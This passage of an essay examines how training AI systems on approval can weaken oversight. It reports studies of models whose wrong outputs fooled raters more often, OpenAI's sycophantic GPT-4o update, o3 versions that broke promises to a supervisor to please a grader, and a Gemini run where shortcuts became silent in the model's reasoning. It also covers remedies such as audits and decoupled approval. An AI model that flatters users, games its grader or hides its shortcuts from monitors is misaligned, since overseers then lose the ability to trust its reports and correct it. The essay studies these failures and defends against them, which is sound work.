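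For the questions, the researchers tried two sets of existing human ratings, one from the same kind of task and one from a public website where people compare chatbots. They had too few ratings of programs, so they imitated a rater by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose two because people in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

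| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, ratings from the website | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. After the models had trained on ratings from the same task, raters' judgments were less accurate than chance.

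The raters' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones, fell even though they spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds compared with 540). Greater leniency alone does not explain this. Approvals and errors both rose by about 14 points while correctness barely changed, so nearly all the additional errors must have been wrong programs that raters approved. If the raters had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected fewer correct programs, but they did not.

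The raters' ability to detect errors fell because the errors had changed. After training, the model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, were harder to read, and contained fewer of the errors that raters look for first. When the model answered questions, its invented evidence became more convincing. Seeded errors taken from an older version of the model would not reveal this drop.

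The models were small even for 2024, and people given a day to check each program would have caught more errors. The reward for programs was also deliberately weak, though it matched raters' verdicts fairly well. Wen and colleagues tested people only briefly, so their results can't show whether months of such outputs would impair a rater's judgment.

### The GPT-4o update

Wen and colleagues warned that developers who check a few outputs themselves could be misled in the same way. Nearly the opposite happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when a few of its own testers sensed a problem that did not show up in its measurements.

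OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial, but together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

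Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. No test required for release measured it either, although OpenAI's written principles discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that those principles had an entire section on it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction, and later said this was "the wrong call".

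The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use, so a model that had learned to get a thumbs-up would naturally do well. The expert testers were judging the model against something other than users' approval.

The incident shows that approval can change a system, but not that anyone's judgment had declined first, since alert people also enjoy agreement. The cause is also not certain, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Fortune reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared the model's hidden instructions from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could have contributed to the problem.

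OpenAI noticed the problem within three days of starting the release, partly from users' feedback, but the change was sudden and many people complained publicly. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A change gradual enough for users to get used to it would not show up in real-time reward, in Carroll and colleagues' sense.

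OpenAI has since promised to block a release over qualitative warning signs even when the user trial looks good.

### When the grader is a program

Developers can avoid relying on tired raters by having software score a system's work, for instance by running tests on code it writes. But the system may then learn to do whatever scores well instead of what its developers intend. This is hard to detect, because the two look the same whenever the intended work also scores highest.

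Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took saved versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed.

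Both copies then faced a task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish. The measure is

gap = promises broken when the grader wants completion − promises broken when the grader wants honesty

The gap was 16 points (40% − 24%) for an early version and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late version. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it was trained on the documents, so the information that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The same information about what leadership wanted made little difference.

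The researchers found a similar trend in neutral matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. The results changed much less between versions when the conflict in the documents was between two of these others, without the grader, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

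Højmark and colleagues studied an automated grader and versions of o3 without safety training, so their figures don't describe the released model's behaviour. One can only infer that a system would track a human overseer's lapses in the same way, but this is a reasonable inference if those lapses affect its reward. OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback and oversight "metagaming". It says such reasoning is harmless in itself but necessary for a model to get around monitoring. A model could behave better because it is being tested, whereas an illness does not change in response to a test.

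The researchers showed that the tendency grew, but not which part of the training caused the growth. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers might eventually be able to use a similar framework to measure how much overseers' mistaken approvals contribute to the tendency's growth.

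### When a check becomes a training signal

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the run. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

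Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the signs in its solutions are a fair guide, by the end it would take 126 in the same amount of work, 46 of them silently. An overseer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though silent shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

This run was small and was not part of any released model. But Google compared it with a similar run in which training had no access to the reasoning, and the model in that run mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the first model to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa cite the first run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

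Developers may also not know how easily a model can hide things. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not exist yet.

### Keeping tests and audits separate

An organisation should keep its tests of overseers out of the AI system's training data, because a record of which seeded errors an overseer missed could teach the system which errors get through. Many systems collect every approval automatically, so someone has to remove the seeded outputs before the data reaches the developers. The organisation should store the list of seeded outputs where neither the overseers nor the AI system can read it.

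Choosing between versions of a system can cause the same harm as training. Suppose the pharmacy compares two versions of its coding agent on 1,000 proposed changes each. The overseers reject 16% of sound changes from both. They catch 84% of version A's faults but only 30% of version B's, because B's are harder to see.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 50 | 80 |
| Sound changes approved | 798 | 773 |
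| Faulty changes approved | 8 | 56 |
| All approvals | 806 | 829 |

If the pharmacy picks the version with more approvals, it will choose B, which has more faults than A, and the overseers miss seven times as many of B's. If someone instead thoroughly examined 200 approved changes from each version, they could expect to find about 2 faults from A and 13 or 14 from B.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that preference-based training can be part of oversight only if someone audits the approvals against an independent measure. This could be a slow review by someone who has never used the agent, or a count of customers whom the site later charged twice. They also suggest comparing the agent's account of its work with the raw log, and tracking whether its style changes when overseers seem tired. Tracking style would test the loop fairly directly. If the agent's summaries became shorter and more confident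 whenever reviewers were tired, it might be adapting to them, though the tasks might also be simpler at those times. Mitchell and colleagues have not tried either idea.

Training the agent on the audit's results could improve it, since they are more accurate than ordinary approvals, but the audit would gradually lose its value as a check. An organisation that wants both the improvement and the check could divide the audited changes at random, train on one half and never let the other half influence training.

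### Asking about actions the system did not take

Another remedy is decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020. The system takes one action, but the overseer rates another, independently drawn action that the system could have taken. The system learns only from that rating.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent can send its overseers a full list of risks or a short, reassuring message. With a clear head, they would rate the list 7 out of 10 and the message 5. But receiving the message relaxes them, which adds 3 points to whatever they rate next. Let A(x) be the clear-headed rating of action x, and k(x) the amount that taking x inflates the next rating. In ordinary training, the agent observes

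rating of x = A(x) + k(x)

The list earns 7 + 0 = 7 and the message 5 + 3 = 8, so the agent learns to send the message. With decoupled approval, the action rated, y, has no connection with the action taken:

average rating of y = A(y) + average of k over the actions taken

If the agent sends each kind of message half the time, the average inflation is 1.5 whichever message the overseers are rating. The list now averages 8.5 and the reassuring message 6.5, so the agent learns to send the list. Both ratings are still inflated, but by the same amount, so the inflation no longer favours either message.

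Decoupling fails if the thing being rated inflates its own rating. Overseers have to read the reassuring message to judge it, and reading it may relax them. Decoupling therefore wouldn't have helped Wen and colleagues' raters, who were misled by the arguments they were judging. It also wouldn't help an overseer who has come to prefer reassuring messages in general. The decoupled feedback behind Everitt and colleagues' 2q condition has a similar limit.

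It also takes more work, because people have to rate things that never happened, and nobody can check those ratings against results. A programmer can judge an alternative code change by reading it, but may find it hard to say how customers would have reacted to it.

### Whether better systems would protect judgment

Some people think the problem will shrink as AI systems become better aligned. A system that served its overseers' real interests would point out its own weak spots, tell them when a decision needed more time, and leave them enough of the work to keep their skills. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that "guardian agents" could watch for signs of declining oversight and alert the user. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines.

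Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for correct outputs, checked against the full set of tests or the verified answers. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. So a better reward reduced the problem, and reinforcement learning alone did not make errors hard to catch. OpenAI's account also suggests that the choice of reward matters, since another reward signal had limited sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people did better on the AI's wrong answers after seeing a case for both sides, which hints that AI could help people notice its errors.

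None of these results shows that people's own judgment improved and stayed better after the AI was gone. The remedy in Wen and colleagues' experiment also depends on knowing the right answers, and organisations need overseers most where nobody knows those answers. Mitchell and colleagues reply to the optimists that people often prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these make them less sceptical, so preferences are a poor guide to whether oversight is working. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt.

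I think the optimists could be right about how a well-aligned system would behave, but developers would still need to know that they had built one. If their main evidence is that overseers are satisfied, a system that protected people's judgment could look the same as, or worse than, one that flattered them, because people dislike being told to slow down.

To separate the two, an organisation could randomly give half its overseers an agent trained on approvals and the other half an agent trained on audited results. After six months, both groups would check the same unfamiliar outputs without AI help, including some with known faults that neither agent had produced. If the overseers whose agent was trained on audited results had kept or improved their skill while the others' skill had declined, that would be good evidence for the optimists, whichever agent the overseers said they preferred.
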